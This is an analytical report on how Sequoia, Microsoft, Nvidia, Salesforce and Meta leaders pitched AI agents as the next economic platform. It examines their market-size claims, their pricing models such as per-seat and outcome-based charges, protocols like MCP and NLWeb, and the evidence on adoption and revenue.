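# Technology executives and investors on AI agents as the next economic platform

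## What the claim means, and Sequoia's argument for it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and works towards it over many steps, using other software, without anyone directing each step. An AI tool answers or assists while a person decides on and carries out each action. A chatbot that drafts a reply to an unhappy customer is a tool, whereas a system that reads the complaint, looks up the order, issues the refund and closes the case is an agent. Everyday usage is looser. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), began the firm's podcast episode *What is an AI agent* by admitting "a good amount of disagreement" over the word.

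From late 2024 several of the most powerful people in technology said that agents would be the next great platform for business. A platform, in this trade, is a layer of technology on which other companies build and sell their own products, as they did on Windows and then on the web. The owner of the layer usually profits from whatever the others build, so the word comes easily to people who own one. Five speakers made the best-known versions of the claim:

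- October 2024: Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies, argued that agents would let such companies sell finished work.
- Late 2024: Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and an agent product called Agentforce, took to describing agents as "digital labor".
- January 2025: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called agents a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity.
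- January 2025: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which lives on advertising and builds its own AI models, predicted that AI would soon do the job of a mid-level software engineer.
- May 2025: Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which sells office software, cloud computing and the Copilot assistants, announced an "open agentic web" on which agents make decisions and do tasks for people and organisations.

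The claim that agents are the next platform raises the question of what customers will pay for. Most business software is sold by the seat, meaning that the customer pays for each person who uses it. Agents undermine this model because a customer whose agent does the work of ten clerks needs ten fewer seats. The alternative is outcome-based pricing, which charges for each finished piece of work, such as a resolved complaint. Nadella has objected to this kind of pricing, but Sequoia's whole argument is based on it.

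### From reasoning to finished work

That argument appeared in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1*, by the partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady. It starts from inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on an answer rather than during training. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model that uses extra computing on a question before it answers. Huang and Grady explained the idea through AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human moves, but it could not beat the best players by imitation alone. It overtook them when it had time during the game to simulate possible continuations, score each one and pick the best, and more time made it stronger still. OpenAI's results for o1 showed a similar relation between computing time and performance in a language model.

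Scoring is the hard part. A program can play a game of Go to the end to see who won, or run a piece of code to see whether it works, but no such test exists for a travel itinerary or the first draft of an essay. The two partners wrote that this is why o1 was strong in coding, mathematics and science and weaker in open-ended work.

They thought a startup would have to surround the model with software built for one trade, because the model would not be enough by itself. Their example was Factory, a company whose "droids" do programming jobs. When asked to move a service from one system to another, a droid maps the dependencies, proposes the changes, adds tests and calls in a human reviewer. After approval, the droid runs the changes and merges the code if the tests pass.

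In the move to the cloud, software companies rented out their programs over the internet, which the partners counted as a $350 billion opportunity. Agents would allow what they called "service-as-a-software", in which the vendor does the job and charges for it. Vendors could then compete for everything companies spend on services, a market "measured in the trillions of dollars". The model case was Sierra, whose agents talk to customers on companies' websites. It charges for each issue resolved instead of for each user. Another example was XBOW, which tests a company's security by simulated attack. Human testers are expensive, so most firms hire them only when they must. A cheap automated test could run all year round, so XBOW would be selling work that nobody had been buying.

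Few startups could begin at that point. When Sierra's agent fails, it hands the customer to a person, but many trades have no comparable fallback. The partners therefore described a common path in which a startup releases its product as a copilot, with a person in the loop, and uses that record to earn the right to run it as an autopilot, without one. They gave GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, as an example.

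The first step of Sequoia's argument has held up well, but the last is doubtful. Sequoia's partners say the new models did best where a machine could check the answer. But their market figure, in the trillions of dollars, includes much spending on advice, negotiation and taste, which no machine can check in that way.

### What Sequoia stood to gain

Sonya Huang and Grady named six young companies as the new cohort: Sierra, XBOW, Factory, Glean (an assistant for office work), Harvey (legal work) and Abridge (medical notes). Sequoia had invested in at least five of them, and Abridge is the doubtful one. Sequoia's website has company pages for Sierra, XBOW and Glean, and also for Day AI, whose self-generating customer database the partners presented as a "glimpse of the future". The firm led a $15 million round that valued Factory at $120 million and a $20 million seed round at XBOW, and announced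 these investments on its site in *Partnering with Factory* and *Partnering with XBOW*. The evidence for Harvey is a third-party directory, Startups Gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Sequoia*.

The essay also advises investors on where to invest, calling infrastructure a "terrible place for venture capitalists to be" and applications the most interesting layer. Grady now runs Sequoia with Alfred Lin, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. In August 2026, the firm committed $10 billion to AI and to the return of manufacturing, defence and energy production. Dina (2026) reported in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’* that this was the largest investment commitment in the firm's 54-year history.

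In *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*, the newsletter writer Linas Beliūnas (2026) described a presentation that Grady recorded in September 2026 for Boston College's investment committee. Grady said the valuations of startups in seven recent Sequoia deals had risen about 31-fold on average within a month. A venture firm can see gains of that kind before customers prove it right, because the gains come from what the next investor believes about the size of the market.

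### Why the market is not the revenue

An addressable market is all the spending a product could in principle compete for, not a forecast of its sales. In an invented example, a firm employs 100 support staff at $60,000 each, $6 million in all, and pays $180,000 a year for their software seats. The staff handle a million tickets a year, so each ticket costs $6 in wages. The firm then buys an agent that resolves half a million of those tickets at $1 each, $500,000 in all.

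| The invented firm, per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages for all support staff | $6,000,000 |
| Wages for the half-million tickets the agent takes over | $3,000,000 |
| What the agent's vendor earns at $1 a ticket | $500,000 |
| What all the software seats brought in | $180,000 |

The vendor earns $500,000, nearly three times what all the department's seats brought in, and that part of Sequoia's case is sound. But this is only a sixth of the wages for the same work, and no technology company receives the other $2.5 million. The firm keeps that money if it halves its staff. If it lets nobody go, it saves nothing and pays an extra $500,000.

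Competition then pushes the dollar price down. The human wage sets a ceiling for the first contract, but a second vendor can rent the same models and offer 50 cents, and a third can offer less. At 36 cents a ticket, the vendor earns exactly as much from selling the work as it used to earn from selling seats for the tool, and below that it earns less.

Vendors also have to pay for the computing used to resolve each ticket. In a Stanford lecture reported by Zhao Ying in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*, Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter Capital estimated gross margins of 0 to 30 per cent for AI applications, against 80 or even 90 per cent for ordinary software. At 30 per cent, the invented vendor keeps $150,000 of its $500,000 in revenue, while a seller of seats at 80 per cent keeps $144,000 of its $180,000. Selling work instead of a tool almost triples revenue but hardly changes gross profit.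 Agrawal also estimated that about three-quarters of some $300 billion in new AI revenue had gone to chipmakers. That is in some tension with the view that applications are the best layer to be in, though Sequoia's claim was about where venture investors could win, not which layer was largest.

Few real prices are available, but Sierra charges $5 per resolved ticket against $20 for a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), a summary of an interview with another partner at the firm. That is a quarter of the human price, higher than the sixth invented for the example, but the figure comes from an investor in Sierra. Beliūnas (2026) gave a far lower ratio in March, saying that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, the $3 million of wages in the example would become $90,000 of AI spending, half of what the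 seats brought in.

### The model companies did not stop at the API

The most obvious threat was that OpenAI or Anthropic would sell the agents themselves. Sonya Huang and Grady answered that it was both appealing and "economically rational" for the model companies to offer only an API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software can use their models, and leave the products to others. The partners reasoned that great researchers don't want to learn the details of every trade's workflow. Their one exception was ChatGPT.

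The prediction failed first in software engineering. Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and OpenAI released one called Codex in May 2025. By January 2026, in Sequoia Capital's essay *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Sonya Huang themselves credited Claude Code with the breakthrough that made agents work. They still said that application companies should design the software around an agent, but their best examples included Claude Code, which a model company makes, along with the droids of Factory, a company Sequoia had invested in.

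Their reasoning about researchers overlooked what is particular to code. Staff at model companies write software all day, so they did not have to learn another profession's workflow. Machines can also check code, and the 2024 essay had named that kind of checking as the condition for strong reasoning. Software was the largest opportunity as well. In March 2026 Julien Bek put software engineering at over half of all use of AI tools across the professions, with every other category in single digits.

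The original reasoning is stronger in insurance claims or hospital billing, where the rules are obscure and the data is private. But the model companies are moving into those areas too. Grady's briefing covered their "Deploy Co" arms, which Beliūnas describes as consulting armies that compete directly with application startups. Part of a consultant's job is to learn clients' messy workflows. Sequoia is partly hedged against the outcome because it also holds stakes in the model companies OpenAI and xAI.

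### How the thesis changed

Sequoia restated its case about every six months, with important changes. At the firm's conference in May 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025*, the partner Konstantine Buhler looked ahead to an "agent economy". Machine-made notes on the keynote, Coconote's *AI Market and Future Outlook* (2025), describe it as a network of lasting agents that exchange resources, keep track of whom to trust, and work with people and one another. Buhler's three technical conditions for it were persistent identity for agents, common communication protocols, and security. This is closer to a platform than anything in the 2024 essay, where agents sold work to companies but did not deal with one another. The market claim also became vaguer and larger, and ProductGeeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum* gives it as at least ten times the software market at the start of the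 cloud transition.

In January 2026, Grady and Sonya Huang declared that AGI, artificial general intelligence, had arrived. They defined it as "the ability to figure things out" and said they had no authority to offer a technical definition. They added a third ingredient to the earlier two, which were knowledge from training and reasoning at inference time. The third is agents that try something, notice that it has failed and try something else. In their example, a founder asks an agent to find a recruit. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative, turns to conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following, and after 31 minutes produces one name and a draft email.

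In the same essay, Grady and Sonya Huang told founders, "Remember all that talk of selling work? Now it's possible." Fifteen months earlier, however, the firm had presented selling work as something AI companies already did. Grady and Huang acknowledged that agents still hallucinated, lost context, and could work reliably for about 30 minutes. By extending a trend measured by the evaluation group METR, they expected agents to handle tasks that take a human expert a full day by 2028. That forecast was too cautious for software, where the strongest models often finished day-long tasks by late 2026.

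Bek's March 2026 essay for Sequoia Capital, *Services*, is the most commercial and useful of the series. A company might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for the accountant who uses it, and Bek wanted startups to go after the $120,000. "A copilot sells the tool," he wrote. "An autopilot sells the work." The 2024 essay had advised most startups to begin as copilots, but Bek argued that in some trades they should now begin as autopilots, for two reasons. First, a company that sells a tool competes with the next version of Claude, which may include the same feature for free, while each new model makes an autopilot's service cheaper and better. Second, a copilot maker that later becomes an autopilot takes work away from its own customers. Bek described Harvey, which the 2024 essay had called an "AI lawyer", as selling to law firms, with the lawyers responsible for the output.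 He conceded that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 had been copilots.

Bek divided work into intelligence, which follows rules, however complicated, and judgement, which rests on experience. He told founders to start with rule-bound work that companies already outsource, since replacing a contractor only requires a change of vendor, while replacing employees requires a reorganisation. This improves on the 2024 argument because it gives a reason why some of the trillions might move before the rest.

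Bek's estimates for ten markets, some of them covering the United States alone, add up to between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion. He considered the work in the largest, management consulting, to be mostly judgement. In general, he put spending on services at six times spending on software. Beliūnas reports that Grady, six months later, put the software market at $650 billion and the services market at $10 trillion to $20 trillion. Six times $650 billion is $3.9 trillion, so the two partners cannot have been counting the same thing. Actual sales are much smaller on any count. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) found that company filings and executives' statements could support between $63 billion and $73 billion of business revenue from AI, including tools, as of May 2026. That is a conservative floor, and it is less than one per cent of Grady's lower figure for services.

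At the April 2026 conference, Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, and Buhler compared the effect on mental work to that of the Industrial Revolution on manual labour. The advice to founders had by then turned defensive. Grady told those who build on top of the model companies to dig moats and to exploit the gap between what models can do and what large corporations have so far put to use. That gap closes as corporations catch up, so it is a weaker basis for a business than the one Sequoia had offered in 2024.

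### Cahn's question

In June 2024, four months before the essay on o1, Sequoia published partner David Cahn's *AI's $600B Question*, which raised a doubt about all this. Cahn took Nvidia's yearly revenue at its current rate and doubled it, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled it again, because the businesses that buy the computing need a gross margin of 50 per cent. The result was $600 billion, the revenue that someone had to earn from AI to justify a year of spending at that pace. Cahn credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion of new AI revenue each and six other companies with $5 billion each, which he admitted was generous, and was still $500 billion short.

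Cahn still thought AI had value. He expected the losses to fall mainly on investors and thought cheap computing would help startups. His argument about prices is more relevant to his colleagues' thesis. He argued that when businesses have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, competition almost always pushes prices down to marginal cost, as it did with airlines, unless a few sellers control the market. He was writing about rented computing, but the same pressure applies to agents that resolve tickets, once several vendors can run them on the same models.

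The disagreement became public over the winter. In December 2025, Cahn forecast in *AI in 2026* a "Year of Delays" for data centres and for AGI, which he said informed observers now expected in the 2030s at the earliest. A month later, Grady and Sonya Huang announced that AGI had already arrived, and Grady has since dated its arrival to November 2025. Part of the disagreement is over how to define AGI. They agreed about adoption. Cahn expected the best AI startups to grow faster than ever, although he estimated the industry's revenue from end users at only tens of billions a year.

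The figure in Cahn's question has since grown fivefold. In a July 2026 article carried in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI loses top exec Fidji Simo*, Tim Fernholz of TechCrunch reported that, by Cahn's new numbers, the industry would need $3 trillion of revenue to justify the $1.5 trillion spent on AI infrastructure in 2026. For comparison, Fernholz cited an estimated $60 billion in annual recurring revenue at Anthropic (the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts in force at the time) and the $13 billion that OpenAI reportedly earned in 2025. Even if every dollar of Grady's $650 billion software market went to AI, it would take more than four and a half years to bring in the $3 trillion needed to justify that one year of spending. The people financing the data centres therefore need most of the money to come from the services market.

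## Nadella and Huang: agents as the next computing platform

Microsoft rents out data centres that agents run on and Nvidia supplies the chips, so both companies can make money from an agent without selling the work it does. Their chief executives, Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang, have each described agents as the next stage of computing, but they have different layers in mind.

### Why applications might collapse

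Nadella made his argument in December 2024 on BG2, a podcast hosted by the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner. Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* quotes the passage at length. He said business applications are "CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do to a record. Business logic means the rules, such as requiring a manager's approval for a discount above 15 per cent.

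Suppose a salesperson wants to offer a customer 20 per cent off a large order. The sales program holds the rule about approval, the finance program stores the customer's credit limit, and the warehouse program tracks what is in stock. Today an employee opens each program in turn. Nadella expected an agent to hold all the rules, read the three databases and write the order into each. Once the logic sits in "the AI tier", he argued, the agent can work with any database, and customers can start replacing the databases too. The separate applications would then "collapse" in the sense that they would have lost their rules and their screens.

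Fisher (2024) reported in *Microsoft CEO* that Microsoft meant to do this to its own business applications, the Dynamics line. Dynamics competes with stronger products from Salesforce and SAP, so Microsoft had less to lose than they did. Nadella took a milder position on Excel. He compared using Excel with Copilot to having a data analyst, and Fisher pointed out that this describes an application improved by AI, not one that disappears. The investor Ivan Landabaso, whom Fisher quotes, found the idea compelling but expected moving the rules to be slow and old systems to persist for years.

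Language models also pose a technical difficulty, because they may apply the same instruction differently on two occasions, whereas a rule in ordinary code gives the same result every time and an auditor can read it. Microsoft's products allowed for this by leaving some of the rules in ordinary code. In May 2025 Nadella told developers that Copilot Studio, the company's program for building agents, let them combine language models with deterministic workflows, meaning fixed sequences of steps, according to Roger's Note, which carries a Chinese transcript of the speech.

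His view of the databases also changed. In 2024 he had expected customers to start replacing such back ends. In June 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said that software was alive but that its makers had to rebuild it for agents. His example was Work IQ, which lets agents use the database beneath Microsoft 365, the company's office suite. Microsoft charges for this use.

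### The open agentic web

Nadella made a broader version of the claim on 19 May 2025 at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. According to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), he said the shift to AI was "getting into the middle innings", when everything grows to full scale. He compared the moment to Win32 (the interface programs use to work with Windows) in 1991, the web in 1996, and cloud and mobile computing in 2008. He said a few applications whose makers controlled every layer would give way to an open web on which anyone could build agents.

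Those precedents turned out very differently for Microsoft. It owned Win32, but no company owned the web, and Apple and Google came to dominate smartphones. In the cloud, Microsoft became one of a few large providers. An open agentic web could follow any of these patterns, so the comparison is much better evidence that a platform is coming than that Microsoft will profit from it.

The first part of the new web is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives agents a common way to reach outside data and software functions. Linking ten agents to twenty systems could take 200 connectors without a shared protocol, one for each pair, but only thirty with one, because each agent and each system needs only its own.

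An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to a system and lists what the agent may do there, such as "find order" or "issue refund". The model picks a function and fills in the details, the server runs it and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes documentation warning that a server on a user's own computer "runs with your user account permissions", so an agent acting in error can damage anything its user could.

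The second part, NLWeb, was Microsoft's own project. Its developer, R.V. Guha, had earlier created the web standards RSS and Schema.org, according to Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb*. A website's owner loads the site's content into a searchable store and connects a language model, so that people or agents can ask the site questions in ordinary language. Every NLWeb site also works as an MCP server. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared MCP to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, and NLWeb to HTML, the language used to write them.

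Nadella had a strategic reason to want agents to go straight to websites. At Build, he said the last 10 or 15 years had been about "aggregator power", and he thought something big would shift. Aggregators are companies, such as Google, that stand between websites and their readers. Microsoft is a distant second in search, so it would lose little if agents bypassed them.

The third part gives agents identities. Microsoft's Entra directory controls which employees can log in to which systems, and Microsoft announced that agents made with its products would automatically get entries in it. A company can then see which agent changed a record, limit what each agent can reach and shut it off. Microsoft gives away NLWeb and does not own MCP, but companies pay for Entra. More agents would mean more accounts to manage, so Entra is the clearest way for Microsoft to earn money from an open web.

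### Who adopted it

MCP has succeeded. OpenAI supported it from March 2025, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) calls it the predominant protocol for agents. By June 2026 it had passed 110 million downloads a month, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly.

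*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a better guide to what agents do with it, an analysis of 177,436 functions that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Functions that change something in the world, rather than look up information, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of usage. That is good evidence of a move from assistants to agents. But software development accounted for 90 per cent of server downloads, so the web that Nadella described for every business process was still used mostly for programming.

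Few websites have adopted NLWeb, and it has not yet spread the way HTML did. Lumar's *NLWeb endpoint* (2026), part of the documentation for a service that checks websites' readiness for agents, rated adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots" and flat. It found little adoption beyond the partners Microsoft had named at the launch. Two of them, Tripadvisor and O'Reilly Media, had NLWeb in production, but Tripadvisor used it internally and offered agents no public address. In August the project website's security certificate expired. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, still offered installation instructions that month in its *NLWeb*, so the project has not been abandoned.

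Microsoft's usage figures from Build 2025 are easy to misread. Nadella said that GitHub Copilot "has been used by" more than 15 million developers, a count that includes anyone who tried it once and gave up. Microsoft's announcement described the same 15 million as "already using" it. The announcement also said that 230,000 organisations "have already used" Copilot Studio, which again includes any that tried it only once. According to Roger's Note, Nadella added that developers had built more than a million agents connected to Copilot and Teams in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many were still running a month later or how many anyone paid for.

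Two other figures come closer to measuring activity. Scott said that the number of daily users of the agents visible to Microsoft had more than doubled in a year, but he did not give the starting number. Microsoft's Foundry service, which companies use to build AI applications, had processed 100 trillion tokens in three months, five times as many as a year earlier. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and both agents and ordinary chatbots use them. None of these figures measures what outside developers earned on Microsoft's layer, which is what a platform's owner most needs to know.

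### Losing a lead in coding

At the next Build, in June 2026, Nadella announced a "new paradigm" of agentic AI. *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026) covered the speech, and the "again" in its headline implies that Microsoft had lost that position. If owning the layer were enough, Microsoft should have won in AI coding, where it had led. GitHub Copilot arrived early, and Microsoft owned both GitHub, where programmers store their code, and VS Code, the editor in which many of them write it.

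Nadella told Stratechery that Copilot began by completing lines of code, and that Microsoft then added chat and later tasks. "Anthropic showed up with a model", he said, and what changed was "the agent loop", in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again until the job is done. He played down Cursor, a rival editor that had also taken customers from Copilot. He admitted that Microsoft should have foreseen how much load agents would put on GitHub, whose reliability had suffered.

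This is strong evidence that agents displace assistants, as it comes from the executive whose assistant lost ground. It is weaker evidence for Microsoft's platform, because Anthropic overtook Copilot with a better model and loop while Microsoft held most of the surrounding software. Microsoft then built its own office agent, Copilot Cowork, by "working closely with Anthropic", according to its launch announcement. Nadella said that Cowork could now run on several companies' models, but the interviewer, Ben Thompson, found no documentation of this.

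Microsoft responded by reducing its dependence on any one supplier. It released seven of its own models at Build 2026, and it keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Nadella wants companies to train models on their own work and keep the results, so that thousands of firms own some AI instead of renting all of it from two laboratories. He said "the new apps are agents" and named coding, security and office work as fields where Microsoft would sell its own agents.

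### Seats, meters and royalties

Nadella now expects customers to pay both per user and by consumption. Extra use of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, and Nadella said that falling computing costs had let Microsoft go more than a decade without raising the price of its office suite. But a person's use is limited by how fast they can click, while a thousand agents querying a database day and night run up a substantial bill.

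Per-seat pricing survives because finance departments like to know their costs in advance. Nadella redefined a seat as a usage allowance, with customers paying for any usage above it. E7, Microsoft's new top package, includes Cowork and software for managing agents, and Thompson put its price at about double the earlier one. He suggested that Microsoft was raising the price per seat because it expected to sell fewer seats. Nadella disagreed because he expected agents to bring in new usage, much as the cloud had brought in customers who never bought a server.

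He was less enthusiastic about outcome-based pricing, on which Sequoia's service-as-a-software depends. He said it "is also called royalty", and that a customer with a great result does not want to share it. This objection applies to a vendor that charges a percentage of the savings, but hardly to a fixed fee like Sierra's, which takes no share of the customer's gains.

The two methods also put the risk of failure on different people. If an agent uses 40 cents of computing per attempt and succeeds half the time, a vendor paid $1 per success spends 80 cents to get it and keeps 20. A vendor that charges 60 cents per attempt collects $1.20 per success and keeps 40. If the success rate falls to one in four, the first vendor loses 60 cents on every success, while the second keeps 80. A company that sells computing therefore has reason to prefer charging per attempt, at least until its customers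 notice that they are paying for the failures.

Nadella expects buyers to measure results closely and switch to cheaper models. At Build he showed an agent for the food company Land O'Lakes that got the same outcome from a model a hundredth of the size. For now, though, Microsoft has more demand than it can serve. It was turning away young AI laboratories that wanted to rent its chips, and Nadella said dollar profits from infrastructure were getting close to those from its high-margin businesses. That puts a growing part of Microsoft in much the same position as Nvidia.

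### Huang's trillions

Huang set out his version on 6 January 2025 at CES, the electronics show in Las Vegas. He described AI as a sequence of four steps. Perception AI recognises images, words and sounds, and generative AI produces them. Agentic AI can "perceive, reason, plan and act", and physical AI will do the same in robots and vehicles. Kinney (2025), in *NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI*, reported all four steps. The company's own summary (NVIDIA, 2025) omits the agentic step and applies the quoted definition to physical AI.

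Reports also disagree about what the "multi-trillion-dollar opportunity" refers to. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'* (Seipel, 2025) applied it to agents, while Kinney applied it to agents and robots together. In the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *RTX 5090 makes a stunning debut* (2025), Huang counts 30 million software engineers and a billion knowledge workers worldwide, then says AI agents are probably the next robotics industry and could be worth trillions. The sum therefore refers to agents that do office work, but he was calling them a kind of robot, which explains the confusion. He gave a separate figure, $50 trillion, for the manufacturing and logistics industries that physical AI would change.

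His trillions, like Sequoia's, describe an addressable market, and he gave no date or price. If he meant $2 trillion a year, that would be $2,000 for each of the billion workers, which is expensive for software but cheap for labour.

Huang also predicted that a company's IT department would become "the HR department of AI agents". Fortune (2025) took this as a bold forecast about human resources, but Huang was also describing a product, Nvidia's NeMo software, which lets a company teach an agent its vocabulary, show it examples of good work, correct it, and limit what it may do and see. He compared the process to taking on new employees. Nvidia planned to reach companies through software makers such as SAP and ServiceNow. It also gave away blueprints for building agents, which makes commercial sense because Nvidia can sell more chips as more people build agents.

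### Why agents need more chips

Huang called agentic AI "a perfect example of test-time scaling", his name for inference-time compute. An agent uses more computing than a chatbot because it calls models many times, and each call may involve long reasoning that nobody reads. One model may talk to the user while another searches files and a third checks the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Huang observed that a person can read only about 20 or 30 tokens a second, which used to limit how fast a model could usefully generate text, but that limit doesn't apply when the text is only for the model's own use.

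In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers a question in one call and 500 tokens. An agent given a related task makes 40 calls of 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 80,000 tokens, or 160 times as many. Huang said that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips delivered three times the performance per dollar of the previous generation. At that rate, the agent's task on Blackwell would still cost more than 50 times as much as the chatbot's answer on the old chips.

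Nvidia gains whether the winning agent company is Sierra, Microsoft or Anthropic, provided that the winner still buys from Nvidia. The agent's success at a task also matters little to Nvidia, because a failed attempt uses computing too. But Google runs its models on chips it designed itself, and Nadella argued to Stratechery that a company should design its chips and models together. Small models like those he showed for Land O'Lakes would also reduce the computing needed for each task.

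So far, spending on AI has fit Huang's argument well. Apoorv Agrawal estimates that chipmakers had taken about three-quarters of new AI revenue. By David Cahn's rule of thumb, half of the $1.5 trillion going into AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $750 billion, would pay for chips from all makers. The size of the demand has changed more than Huang's explanation of it. The summary that opens NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his keynote at GTC, the company's conference, lists inference, reasoning, agents and physical AI as the workloads behind its growth.

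Nadella's claim requires more than Huang's does. For agents to be a platform in Microsoft's sense, outside developers have to build them on Microsoft's layer, find customers and earn enough to stay, even though they could build directly on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models instead. MCP's success doesn't show that they will, because MCP works equally well for companies that buy nothing from Microsoft. Huang's claim requires only that total computing keep rising. A price war could bankrupt most of the companies that sell agents without hurting Nvidia, as long as the survivors or their investors kept paying for chips.

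## Benioff and Zuckerberg: agents as workers

Marc Benioff and Mark Zuckerberg compared agents to employees. That comparison is easier to check than a claim about platforms, because companies track the number and cost of their employees. Benioff wanted to sell agents to other companies, while Zuckerberg wanted to use them in his own company first.

### Digital labor

In September 2024, Salesforce launched Agentforce, which companies use to build agents that work from their Salesforce customer records. That December, in Fortune's *Agentic AI is a ‘new labor model, new productivity model’* (2024), Benioff said "software is about to become digital labor". He expected digital workers to replace some human workers, help others and do some jobs nobody had done before. He added that he had "very little expertise" in these areas.

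Benioff's main example was of an agent doing new work. After he ruptured his Achilles tendon, no one at the hospital had time to ask whether he had finished his medicine or to book his repeat blood test. An agent could do both by text message. His host, Diane Brady, said it sounded like a high-end chatbot. Benioff replied that the software was taking a role that a person would otherwise have filled, although no hospital was paying anyone to do this work.

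He also explained why Salesforce should be the one to supply such workers. An agent makes fewer mistakes when it can look up a customer's history and the company's procedures. Salesforce already stored both for 135,000 customers, who only had to switch on Agentforce.

At Davos in January 2025, Benioff said that he and the other chief executives in the room would be the last to lead all-human workforces (Burleigh, 2025, *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead*). He now stressed that agents would support employees, not replace them. Salesforce aimed to get a billion agents to its customers within a year. It has since published counts of deals, tokens and tasks, but these don't show how close it came to that goal.

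Huang, who thought IT departments would become HR departments for agents, took the comparison with employees literally. So did the HR software company Lattice, which announced in 2024 that digital workers would get official employee records, goals and a manager. After an angry reaction online, it dropped the plan within three days.

Benioff called digital labor a "multitrillion-dollar opportunity" in remarks reported in SiliconANGLE's *Dawn of digital labor* (2024), and his figures for the market have ranged from $3 trillion to $12 trillion. The basis for these figures is unclear. The world economy produces a little over $110 trillion a year and roughly half of that goes to labour, so his figures equal between a twentieth and a fifth of all pay worldwide. Like Sequoia's trillions, they describe an addressable market, and Salesforce's own sales don't show which end of the range is more accurate.

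### From conversations to seats

Agentforce cost $2 per conversation at launch. Benioff presented this as a new business model to follow the subscription. It fit the idea of digital labor because customers paid for work rather than for each user. They paid the $2 whether or not the agent solved the problem, so the pricing was not quite outcome-based.

In May 2025 Salesforce added a price of 10 cents per action, meaning each step an agent takes. If an agent looks up an order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and updates the customer's record, the business using it pays 40 cents instead of $2 for the conversation. Only a conversation of more than twenty actions would cost more than before.

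Salesforce then moved back towards per-seat pricing. It sells premium editions of its sales and service programs that include agents and are priced per employee, and it also offers large customers fixed-price agreements. Bookings of the premium editions more than doubled between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Benioff described employees' seats as "durable" on the call about the December 2026 results, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

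This matters to the claim because each seat is sold for a human user. Suppose a firm pays Salesforce $150 a month for each of its 100 support staff, and agents then let it manage with 60. Salesforce would have to charge $250 a seat to earn the same $15,000. Ben Thompson saw the same bet in Microsoft's E7 package. If seats are durable, most customers are keeping their staff and giving them better software, which is the older business of selling AI tools. Buyers may want a predictable bill, as Nadella said of finance departments, but a vendor whose income still depends on its customers' headcount has a reason to hope that agents don't replace too many of their workers.

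### Salesforce's own support staff

Benioff's best evidence came from Salesforce's own customer help site, which used Agentforce. In December 2024 the agent was handling 32,000 conversations a week, resolving 83 per cent of cases and passing half as many to people as before. The company had about 9,000 support staff, and Benioff told Fortune he was wondering whether to move 1,000 to 4,000 of them into sales and other work with customers.

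In late August 2025, Benioff told the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that he had cut support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". Salesforce then said that it was handling fewer cases, had stopped refilling vacant support posts and had moved hundreds of people to other departments. Those moves account for only part of the reduction of about 4,000, and the company did not say how many of the others had resigned and how many it had dismissed.

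This is the strongest evidence for digital labor in Benioff's record, and it is hard to reconcile with what he said at Davos. It still doesn't show that agents did the work of 4,000 people. In December 2024 the volume was 32,000 conversations a week, or eight for each of the 4,000. The volume may have grown a lot by August, and support engineers may spend days on a single hard case. But many of the conversations were probably simple questions that customers would once have answered themselves by searching the help pages.

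### Agentforce's revenue

Outside customers were slower to adopt Agentforce. Salesforce (2025) reported over 9,500 paid Agentforce deals by the end of October 2025, out of more than 18,500 in all. If each paid deal was with a different customer, about 7 per cent of the 135,000 customers who could switch Agentforce on were paying for it. The company put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at more than half a billion dollars, and Alpha Spread, an investment research site, gives it as $540 million. The Alpha Spread figure works out to about $57,000 per paid deal, roughly a support clerk's yearly pay.

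In the same release, Salesforce said ARR had grown 330 per cent in a year, which implies about $125 million at the end of October 2024, a few weeks after the launch. Some of that $125 million very likely came from AI products the company was already selling.

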